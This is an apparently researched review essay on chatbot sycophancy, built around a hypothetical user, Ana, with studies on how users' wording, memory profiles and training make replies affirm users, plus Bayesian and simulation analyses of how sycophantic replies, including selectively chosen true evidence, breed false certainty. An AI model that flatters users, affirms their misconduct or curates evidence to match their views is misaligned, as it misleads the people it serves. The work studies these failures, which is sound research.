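# Do users forget that an agreeable chatbot partly reflects them? Anthropomorphism, source monitoring and self-generated reassurance

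## The question and the ideas behind it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to generate text from very large amounts of human writing. Many people now bring personal matters to them, such as a quarrel or a decision they feel uneasy about. The replies tend to side with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The question here is whether users keep in mind that some of this agreement reflects their own account of the situation.

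A hypothetical user, Ana, cancels on her sister's birthday dinner a few hours before it starts. That evening she feels bad and tells a chatbot that she'd had an exhausting week, that her sister always makes a fuss about birthdays, and that she needed one quiet night. She leaves out that her sister had already moved the dinner once to suit her. She feels better after reading in the reply that her choice was understandable and that looking after herself doesn't make her a bad sister.

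If Ana had told herself the same thing, she might not have believed it, since it's what she would tell herself anyway. On the screen it looks more like a second opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often ask for advice hoping for an outside or unbiased view. But Ana supplied every fact about that evening, and the sister had no chance to give her side.

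### Where the reply comes from

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of documents. To make a chatbot, they format the text as a dialogue. The user's request fills the user's turn, and the model completes the turn of a character that *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the Assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the model further to make the Assistant's turns more helpful and less harmful.

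On every turn, the model receives the whole conversation again, as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health. It also receives hidden instructions from the company and, in some products, stored notes about the user. So Ana's message is part of the text that the model continues, and her wording shifts the probabilities of everything after it. "Exhausting week" and "one quiet night" make a sentence about self-care likely. If she had written that she bailed because she couldn't be bothered, a different reply would have become likely. After a few exchanges, the model is also continuing its own earlier sympathetic replies, which came partly from her opening message.

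Ana's wording is one of several influences on the reply. The model also draws on what people in general have written about family obligations and tiredness, and post-training shapes the reply too. A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score sample replies and developers tune the model towards the kind that score well. Validation feels good to the scorers, so Dohnány and colleagues argue that models can pick up a habit of validating. The reply therefore only *partly* reflects Ana, and the extent of her influence has to be measured.

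In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) imagines another family case, in which she asks Claude how to get hold of a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. The reply accepts the "difficult family situation" as true and suggests options such as talking to the mother or instructing a lawyer. It contains no flattery, but it presents a premise that came entirely from the user as if both parties had established it.

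### The terms

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. Researchers have measured it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false factual claims, endorsing the user's conduct in a personal conflict, supporting political views the user already holds, and not questioning how the user has framed a request for advice. Ana's case involves at least endorsing the user's conduct and not questioning the user's framing.

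Personal advice usually has no correct answer to check against, so it is hard to tell when a reply goes "beyond what is warranted". In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) address this with the sociological idea of face, the positive self-image that a person tries to maintain in an interaction. They count a reply as socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, including when it simply accepts a doubtful premise. In one of their examples, a longboarder who has had some bad falls and has nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. The sycophantic reply offers strategies for fearlessness without mentioning that the fear may be sensible. A reply can even validate users by disagreeing with them. In the *Science* version of the sycophancy paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that "You did what's right for you" validates a user who has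 just written "I think I did something wrong", even though it contradicts them.

Agreement, flattery and one-sidedness can also occur separately. A reply could give Ana five reasons for staying home and none for going, without complimenting her. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scores the three separately, and its main measure is how far the considerations in a chatbot's messages favour the user's initial leaning over the alternative.

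*Mirroring* is the part of a reply whose content or stance comes from what the user said, whether or not it is flattering. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring. They distinguish overly agreeable or flattering replies from replies that adopt the user's viewpoint, for instance by describing a news article from a liberal or conservative angle without endorsing either. Defining mirroring broadly is useful because mirroring and flattery can occur separately. A bare summary of Ana's message is nearly all mirroring, while "You're a wonderful sister" is flattery that draws little on what she wrote.

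Mirroring and sycophancy mix in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a chatbot rephrases something the user said, extends it, and adds that the idea has grand implications. The study counts any reflective summary as sycophantic. Under the definitions above, such a summary is mirroring, and it is also sycophantic only if it affirms more than the situation warrants.

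*Human-like framing* means the wording, tone, names or descriptions that present a chatbot as a person-like partner. A company can adjust some of this, but probably not all of it. *The persona selection model*, a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that human-like behaviour is the default result of training on human text, and that Anthropic wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

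In *mind perception*, the user attributes mental capacities to the chatbot. Psychologists commonly divide these capacities into agency (planning, acting) and experience (feeling). Mind perception can matter even if Ana doesn't believe the chatbot is conscious. Osler describes people who are quite clear that a chatbot is not a real person but still address it as "you". She calls the chatbot in such cases a "quasi-Other".

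*Source monitoring* refers to the mental processes people use to judge where a memory, idea or statement came from. *Monitoring what is real* sets out the standard account, in which people infer a memory's source from features such as sensory detail or traces of their own reasoning, because memories have no labels naming their source. A week later, Ana may remember the thought that she had reached her limit, and she'll have to work out whether she came up with it or read it.

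### The claim in four links

The suspicion about Ana can now be put as a chain:

1. The reply carries the user's view. Ana's account, including what she left out, shapes the judgement that she reads.
2. People discount reassurance that they know to be their own. When Ana tells herself that she did nothing wrong, she gives the thought less weight because of where it came from.
3. Human-like framing hides that origin. The reply seems to come from a partner with its own view of the matter, so Ana doesn't apply the discount.
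4. Her belief then rises further than the evidence warrants. She ends up surer that cancelling was fine, though she has learned little or nothing new about whether it was.

Several writers have described something close to this. Dohnány and colleagues describe a "single-person echo chamber", in which users meet their own interpretations again, distorted and amplified, with what looks like outside validation. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, compare AI sycophancy to a private mirror, since no bystander is there to show doubt. Osler suggests a reason why a human-like partner might matter so much, which is that people check their sense of what is real against other people. When she hears an annoying ringing noise, for example, she asks her partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot that feels like another person can seem to perform the same check, even when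 it is working from the user's version of events.

The claim holds only if every link does. If people readily believe their own pep talks, hiding the origin of a pep talk won't make it more convincing. Or Ana may know that the chatbot has only her side and feel comforted anyway. Her belief may still rise, but not because she lost track of where the reassurance came from. A sycophantic reply can also persuade by ordinary means, such as an argument for staying home that she hadn't thought of. So evidence that agreeable chatbots change people's minds is not yet evidence for this explanation.

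The word "forget" is also ambiguous. Ana might not think about where the reply came from while she is reading it, even though the facts are on the screen above. Or she might be aware of its origin that evening but forget it over the following week, when she remembers only the gist. The first is a lapse of attention or judgement, and the second is a failure of memory. An experiment that measures beliefs right after a chat can only detect the first.

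### Two reasons to discount agreement

People have two quite different grounds for giving someone's agreement less weight, and they are easy to run together.

The speaker may not be independent of the person seeking reassurance. Suppose Ana phones a blunt friend who wasn't involved, gives the same account she gave the chatbot, and hears that it sounds understandable. The friend isn't flattering her, but the friend's judgement rests on Ana's information, so it adds little on the point where Ana might be wrong.

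Or the speaker may want to please me. Suppose a cousin was at the dinner and saw how the sister took the news, but hopes to borrow Ana's car next week. The cousin knows something Ana doesn't, but Ana should still be wary of the cousin's verdict, because she would probably have heard it whether or not it was true.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a version of the independence problem in which a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot produces examples that fit it. A user who treats the examples as independent evidence is reasoning in a circle, and grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. Even a perfectly rational reasoner with no vanity makes this mistake if they are wrong about where the examples came from.

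The concept of flattery is harder to apply to a chatbot. Du and colleagues stress that human flattery is strategic and serves the flatterer's interests, whereas a chatbot's agreement emerges from training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. On that view, the chatbot does not literally want to please Ana. But training may still have made a favourable reply likely whatever she had done, so the practical worry remains.

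One check is to ask about the same matter from the other side. Batista and Griffiths suggest asking a chatbot either whether movies are getting longer or whether they are getting shorter, and expect an affirming reply whichever question is asked. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies the same idea to conflicts, and uses the term moral sycophancy for taking the user's side, whichever party the user is. If Ana's sister typed in her own version and also read that her reaction was understandable, the two replies would be good evidence that each one reflected its user's view. They wouldn't settle which reason for discounting the replies applies, because the sister also told only her side, and a trained lean towards approval would favour her as much as Ana.

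The distinction matters because human-like framing could push the two discounts in opposite directions. A chatbot that seems like a person may seem to have its own judgement, which makes its dependence on Ana easier to overlook. But people also know that people flatter, so warmth could make Ana suspicious, while a flat, machine-like tone would seem objective. If an experiment finds no difference between the two styles, either style has no effect or two opposite effects have cancelled out.

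### What experiments can test

The chain leads to two predictions about influence, meaning a change in what the user believes or intends to do. For Ana, that would be a change in how sure she is that she did the right thing, or in whether she calls her sister. Influence doesn't include whether she liked the chatbot.

One prediction is that agreement should move people more when the chatbot seems human-like. Cheng and colleagues built this comparison into one of their *Science* experiments. Participants imagined themselves in an interpersonal dilemma and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or didn't, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. Let $A_h$ and $N_h$ be the average belief of being in the right after affirming and non-affirming replies in the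 human-like style, and $A_m$ and $N_m$ the same averages for the machine-like style. The claim predicts

$$A_h - N_h > A_m - N_m.$$

If users forget that a warm chatbot's agreement partly reflects their own views, warmth should add more force to its agreement than to its objections. If it adds the same force to both, then warmth makes people more receptive in general, and forgetting isn't needed to explain the effect.

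The other prediction is that a reminder of mirroring should reduce the influence of agreement. Suppose Ana sees this line above the reply: "This answer relies on your own account, and your sister's side is missing." If she had forgotten that, the line should lead her to discount the chatbot's agreement again. An "AI-generated" label wouldn't have this effect, since she already knew she was using a chatbot. The reminder should also reduce the influence of agreement more than that of a well-argued objection. If it reduces both equally, it has probably just made her distrust the chatbot.

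Both predictions assume that Ana discounts her own reassurance. To test that, an experimenter would have to show people the same comforting sentence, labelled as their own writing or as a chatbot's reply, and compare how much it reassured them under each label.

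## How much of a chatbot's reply comes from the user

The first step in the argument is that the reply reflects the user's view. One way to test this is to change part of what the user says, keep the rest the same, and see whether the reply changes. If Ana had written that she was leaning towards an apology, would the chatbot have supported that too?

Ana's view can get into the reply in four ways. She chooses which facts to tell, her phrasing reveals which answer she hopes for, and some products add notes from her earlier chats. The fourth is training, which happened before she typed anything and contains nothing about her. But it determines how far the model adapts its answers to the user's view, so it affects how much the other three matter.

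### How often chatbots take the user's side

In the first study of their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 chatbot models with human advisers. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. They then used another language model to classify whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

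On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The study used only posts where the vote went against the poster, and the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. On the general requests, human advisers affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. On the harmful acts, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time.

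The paper summarizes these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. That figure is about the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it's probably a gap in percentage points. The relative increase on the general requests would be well over 100%.

The rates for general advice and harmful acts also leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, the advice rate covers only 885 of the 3,027 requests. The chatbots therefore affirmed nearly nine in ten of the people to whom they gave a clear verdict, not of everyone who asked for advice. But when Cheng and colleagues prepared their experiments with people, they found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

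In the Reddit study, readers mostly had only the poster's side of the story, as the models did, but still decided that the poster was wrong. The models judged the poster more kindly from much the same text, so missing facts can't explain much of the gap. However, the dataset includes only posts whose authors were voted wrong, so the study would miss the cases where omission works best, when leaving out a damning detail persuades readers to side with the poster.

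In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) tested ten models newer than those 11, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 real stories of conflict at work or in private life. The same ten models then rated the replies on statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective". On a seven-point scale, average scores were low to moderate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 4.3. Replies about personal conflicts scored higher than replies about work. The study had no human advisers for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap Cheng and colleagues found has shrunk.

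*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 102 models, released up to September 2026, on economic choices rather than quarrels. Each model received the same 60 opening messages, which each stated a decision and which way the user was leaning. For example, one user had $3 to share with a stranger and was leaning towards sending a substantial amount. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance shows no trend since 2024.

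Leaning towards the user is not always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or at least some resistance. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 48% across 14 models. So although nearly all chatbots seem to lean towards the user, how often a chatbot goes along with a bad claim depends a great deal on which one Ana uses.

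### What the user says and how they say it

Ana's message doesn't mention that her sister had already moved the dinner once. The model can't take this into account, although it could ask what the sister had done to make the evening possible. It is hard to measure how much such omissions change replies. Asking again from the sister's side wouldn't isolate their effect, because that would change the facts, the wording and the person asking all at once.

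*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers isolated the effect of a prompt's wording, starting with 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). The beliefs and convictions also came in a version about "the user" instead of "I", and all five rewrites had a negated version. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts, including the original questions, ten times. Two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 on features such as flattery and excessive agreement.

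Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Among those forms, most of the increase came between plain statements and statements with "I believe", and "convinced" added only a little more. First-person wording also scored higher than wording about "the user", by a smaller margin.

Some of the gap between questions and statements probably comes from the grading, because a question expresses no position and so leaves little for a reply to agree with excessively. This doesn't explain the differences between statements, beliefs and convictions, which all express a position. The models seem to respond to how committed the user sounds. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who sounded closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who sounded open to it, though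 the messages also differed in content.

Dubois and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. In one version, a separate model rewrote the user's statement as a question, and the answering model received only that question. In another, a single model restated the input as a question before answering it. They compared both with an instruction to answer "without being sycophantic". All three reduced sycophancy. Of the three, the separate rewriter reduced it most and the instruction least. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only slightly, and less than the instruction did.

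The two-model version removes the user's stance from what the answering model reads, so that model has less to agree with. Removing the stance can't restore facts the user left out. If Ana had asked, "Is it wrong to cancel on a sister a few hours before her birthday dinner?", she might have got a more balanced reply, but the model still wouldn't have known that the sister had moved the dinner for her.

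The benefit may be smaller in practice. The prompts were synthetic, each exchange was one turn long, and the claims were general ones about couples or early risers. Scores were also low throughout, with a median of 1 out of 15. Someone who writes three paragraphs about a bad week has already made their view clear, even if they end with a question.

### What the chatbot remembers

Jain and colleagues studied the third route with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten advice scenarios adapted from r/AmITheAsshole posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

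Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile that a model had written from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
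| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile affected agreement much more than the whole history it came from. That's odd if information about the user drives agreement, since the history contains more of it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may partly explain the difference.

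They also tried filling the context with conversations unrelated to any student. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Because there was no user in the added text, these increases can't be reflections of the user and look more like a side effect of long inputs.

In the larger test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which used invented users and 14 models, unrelated text had the opposite effect. A long run of science and coding questions lowered wrongful agreement slightly, by 1.5 points. Putting the user's own profile just before the message raised it by 7 points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference, so the content of the profile does seem to matter in this test. The user's own profile raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. Neither study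 could test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, so the size of the effect in Ana's app is unknown.

Jain and colleagues also measured whether models took on the students' viewpoint. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, with and without a student's chat history, to explain one policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration or taxes. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own politics.

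On average, the history made no significant difference to how closely the model matched the student's views, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics. When students called the model's guess about their views "very accurate", the match was a quarter to half a point closer than when the model could not infer them. So a model needs information about a user to adopt their viewpoint, but not to tell them they did nothing wrong.

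### What training adds

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that models tend to side with the user only partly, if at all, because human raters like validation.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot replies. In most comparisons in two datasets, and in the largest share in the third, the preferred and rejected replies were equally agreeable. When they differed, people favoured the more agreeable reply by a net margin of only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and this margin often came from cases where the user was right. The margin was 23 points in an exception close to Ana's situation, when users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies, made mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters. For the same kind of claim in a dataset with annotators from five countries, people favoured the less agreeable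 reply by 2 points.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. They found that most of it was present before preference training, after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good replies). On every test, the fine-tuned models' sycophancy scores were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

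Different kinds of sycophancy also appeared at different stages of training. Emotional validation rose sharply during fine-tuning, but accepting the user's premise was already common in the pre-trained models, which had only learned to continue text. This makes sense, because a text that starts with an assumption usually keeps it. The Swiss vault in Osler's example may therefore have little to do with anyone's wish to please.

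These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. Many of their fine-tuning examples were also written by larger models that had already gone through preference training, so the human taste for validation could have reached the smaller models through those examples.

Developers increasingly use language models as the raters, which can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for appealing values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After they trained a small Llama model on 20 such guides, one at a time, it wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% with guides that favoured the opposite values. The effect was modest, and they had picked values likely to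 produce it.

### Why a chatbot is only partly a mirror

Du and colleagues' image of a private mirror conveys the missing bystander well, but unlike a mirror, a chatbot can add to what the user brings. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gives an idea of how much it adds. The paper lists 201 considerations that could bear on 30 decisions and checks which ones came up when about 1,500 people discussed those decisions with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

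On average, 62% of the considerations that the chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning and 38% opposed it. An adviser who ignored the leaning would raise about as many considerations for it as against it, so the leaning moved roughly one consideration in eight to the user's side. In the paper's regression, the chatbot raised a given consideration about 40% of the time when it favoured the user's leaning and about 26% when it didn't. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident about their leaning, 23% of the considerations it raised still opposed that leaning.

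The chatbot also gave users information they didn't have. On tasks with a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, people who had talked to it did somewhat better than people who hadn't. They probably wouldn't have done better if it had only reworded their own views. But a model that can add information can also add mistakes. The chatbot's reply to Ana might cite a finding about burnout that doesn't exist, and she would have no reason to suspect that some of her comfort came from a made-up finding.

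A reply can depend heavily on the user without agreeing with them. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on users who wanted support for a premature decision. Unlike the other five, Claude Opus became more cautious when the user was distressed. One of its replies raised the possibility that the user was so exhausted that they just wanted somebody to confirm the choice. The user's state shaped that whole reply, but the reply expressed none of the user's certainty.

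No single percentage can therefore measure how much of a reply comes from the user. The arguments in a reply are especially hard to attribute. Suppose the chatbot's reply to Ana points out that an exhausted guest can spoil a dinner too, which had never occurred to her. She would be right that the idea came from the chatbot. But the chatbot could have made an equally good point about what a birthday means to someone who has already rearranged it once, and it may have chosen the point about exhaustion because of how she told the story.

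## What an echo is worth as evidence

A reply that partly reflects Ana can still tell her something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, gives the amount. It compares how often the chatbot would agree with her if she was right to cancel with how often it would agree if she was wrong. Let $R$ mean that she was right, $W$ that she was wrong, and $A$ that the chatbot agrees:

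$$\frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(W \mid A)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(A \mid W)}$$

After a chatbot agrees with a user, her odds of being right equal her earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the chatbot would agree if she were right divided by the probability that it would agree if she were wrong. If it would agree equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and her odds shouldn't change. How much she should discount the chatbot's agreement therefore depends on how much more likely it is to agree when she is right.

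### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Ana starts out 50% sure that cancelling was fine. An impartial chatbot would agree with her 60% of the time if she was right and 40% if she was wrong, so one agreement multiplies her odds by 1.5 and raises her confidence to 60%. Five independent agreements would multiply her odds by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, and raise her confidence to 88%.

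Now suppose 60% of the replies agree whatever she did, and the other 40% are impartial. The chatbot then agrees with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$ if she was right and $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.76$ if she was wrong. The ratio falls to about 1.1.

| Replies that agree automatically | Agreement if Ana is right | Agreement if Ana is wrong | Her belief after one agreement | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
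| None | 60% | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 84% | 76% | 52.5% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If human-like framing leads Ana to treat the second chatbot as if it were the first, she will be 26 points too confident.

A user who has learned that a chatbot is sycophantic should trust its praise less but its criticism as much as before. The second chatbot objects 16% of the time if she was right and 24% if she was wrong, the same two-to-three ratio as for the impartial chatbot. It takes about four of the second chatbot's agreements to offset one of its objections.

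The 88% also depends on five separate judgements, but the replies in a single conversation all build on the same opening message. If they only repeat one impartial judgement, Ana should stop at 60%. Even 60% depends on her account reading somewhat differently if she had been unfair to her sister. If she would have told much the same story either way, an honest reader would agree about as often in both cases, and the ratio would be close to 1 even without sycophancy.

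### Agreement also makes the source look better

Ana has to judge the chatbot as well as her own conduct, and she may use its agreement to judge both. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe older economic work on why this can be reasonable. Suppose she is already 80% sure of something. A perfectly informed source would agree with her 80% of the time and a coin toss 50%, so agreement is a sign of a good source. But she is judging the source by her own opinion, and research they cite found that even slightly biased reasoning leads people who do this to trust like-minded sources too much.

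Their own model gives another reason the mistake may last. Users often accept an answer they expected and check one that surprises them. In the model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised and gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best with answers that exaggerate, moving away from what the user expected. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, some of the company's best answers are sycophantic, because users are less likely to check an answer close to their own view. This theoretical result doesn't establish that any company reasons this way. But Ana would probably check a reply more carefully if it told her to apologise.

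*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, an experiment registered for May 2026, has people answer multiple-choice questions, read an AI's answer, and then state how likely the AI is to be correct, with a reward for accuracy. This would directly measure how much more people trust an answer because it matches their own.

### Evidence made from the user's own hypothesis

In the worked example the chatbot only agrees or objects. In the analysis by Batista and Griffiths it supplies examples, which feel more like evidence. A user has seen some initial data $d_0$ and gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. She picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, with a chance equal to the probability she gives it, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores $h^*$ and returns examples from the real world, and with enough of them she settles on the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic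 chatbot returns an example $d_1$ of the kind one would expect if $h^*$ were true. She takes it for an ordinary example and updates as usual:

$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) = \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\, p(h' \mid d_0)}$$

To see where such users end up on average, one has to average over the hypotheses they might state and the examples they might then receive. Across all of them, a given example turns up with probability $\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\, p(h^* \mid d_0)$. This is the same sum as the one under the fraction, so the two cancel:

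$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = \int p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)\, \mathrm{d}d_1 = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The chatbot generates its examples from the users' expectations, so each kind of example appears as often as they expected. The users therefore learn nothing as a group, and their average belief doesn't change.

The result is different for individual users. Suppose 100 people are in Ana's position, each 50% confident that they were right to cancel. Fifty tell the chatbot they were right, and fifty tell it they were wrong. With the same probabilities as before, the first group receives a consideration in favour of cancelling 60% of the time and the second group 40% of the time. After one round, the first group averages 52% and the second 48%. If everyone keeps telling the chatbot the same thing for long enough, the first fifty become certain they were right and the second fifty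 become certain they were wrong, whatever actually happened, while the average across all 100 stays at 50%.

An experiment that compared only these 100 people's average beliefs before and after would therefore find no effect. To detect one, the researchers would have to separate users by what they believed at the start.

The derivation doesn't require a chatbot that seems human. Batista and Griffiths point to research on search engines, where people type "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't correct for the slant this gives the results. People don't mistake a results page for a person, so if they make the same error with a chatbot, its human-like manner may have little to do with the error.

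### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. For someone who guesses "goes up by two", 8-10-12 is a true example of the rule but can't reveal the mistake.

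| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to praise the participant's thinking but gave it no instructions on choosing sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. They did no worse than people who used the default chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples, a form of mirroring, did more damage than the flattering tone.

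The large gap between the default chatbot and random sequences comes from an exploratory comparison. Contrary to one preregistered prediction, sequences that fitted the guess did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than sequences that contradicted it. The confidence results are much clearer, but the 57-point fall mostly reflects people correctly noticing that their first guess was wrong. The default chatbot raised confidence only a little, and its main effect was to keep confidence from falling when it should have.

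Among people who saw random sequences, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sequences that fitted their guess. This uneven dropout can't explain the result. Even if every missing person had become 100 points more confident, average confidence in the random group would still have fallen by more than 30 points.

It is harder to know how far the finding applies to Ana. Participants earned $1.10 for a task that typically took about five minutes and concerned a rule they had no reason to care about. They also couldn't know how the chatbot chose its sequences, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made the right correction if they had known.

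### Simulated users who know about sycophancy

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users with and without that knowledge. Each user starts at 50% on a yes/no question and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In every round she states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6. With probability $\pi$ it gives the reply that will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it must invent evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

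The naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. With an impartial chatbot, she almost never becomes sure of a falsehood, but the risk is significantly higher when one reply in ten is sycophantic, and it keeps rising as that share grows. When all the replies are sycophantic, half of the users become sure of a falsehood, because the replies carry no information about the world and each user follows whichever opinion she happened to state first. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that makes things up regardless of what the user thinks. It misled naive users less often than the sycophantic one, since their false beliefs didn't shape its next reply.

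Next, the researchers barred the chatbot from lying, so it could only choose whichever of two true pieces of evidence better suited the user. This lowered the risk for the naive user, but the risk still rose with $\pi$, because true evidence can often support a user who is wrong. Each piece supports her with probability 0.4, so the chance that at least one of two does is $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%. With ten pieces, the chance is over 99%. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about tiredness and family dinners, so it can nearly always produce a true statement that supports Ana's side.

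The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates that rate, $\pi$, while also working out the matter itself. Her risk is far lower than the naive user's at every level of sycophancy. With a very sycophantic chatbot, she usually notices that the replies follow her opinions, stops relying on them, and stays near 50%, which keeps her safe but means she learns nothing about the matter.

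But knowing doesn't remove the risk entirely. The risk stays higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, and starts to decline at 60%. Extreme sycophancy is easy to detect because it never produces an objection, which helps explain the decline. Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, knows that 60% of chatbots agree with everything and the rest are impartial. After five agreements in a row, she should be 97% sure that hers always agrees, and only 51% sure that she was right to cancel.

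A milder bias towards agreement is much harder to detect. If 30% of replies agree automatically, the chatbot agrees 58% of the time with a user who is wrong, while an impartial chatbot agrees 60% of the time with a user who is right. From the agreements alone, Ana could hardly tell the two cases apart even after 100 replies. She could tell them apart by occasionally arguing the other side to see whether the chatbot followed her. But a user who states what she believes argues the other side less often as she grows more confident. At 95% confidence, the simulated user does so in only one round out of 20.

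With both remedies in place, the informed user still faces less risk than the naive user, but a chatbot limited to true statements misleads her more often than one that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical signs of sycophancy than inventions do.

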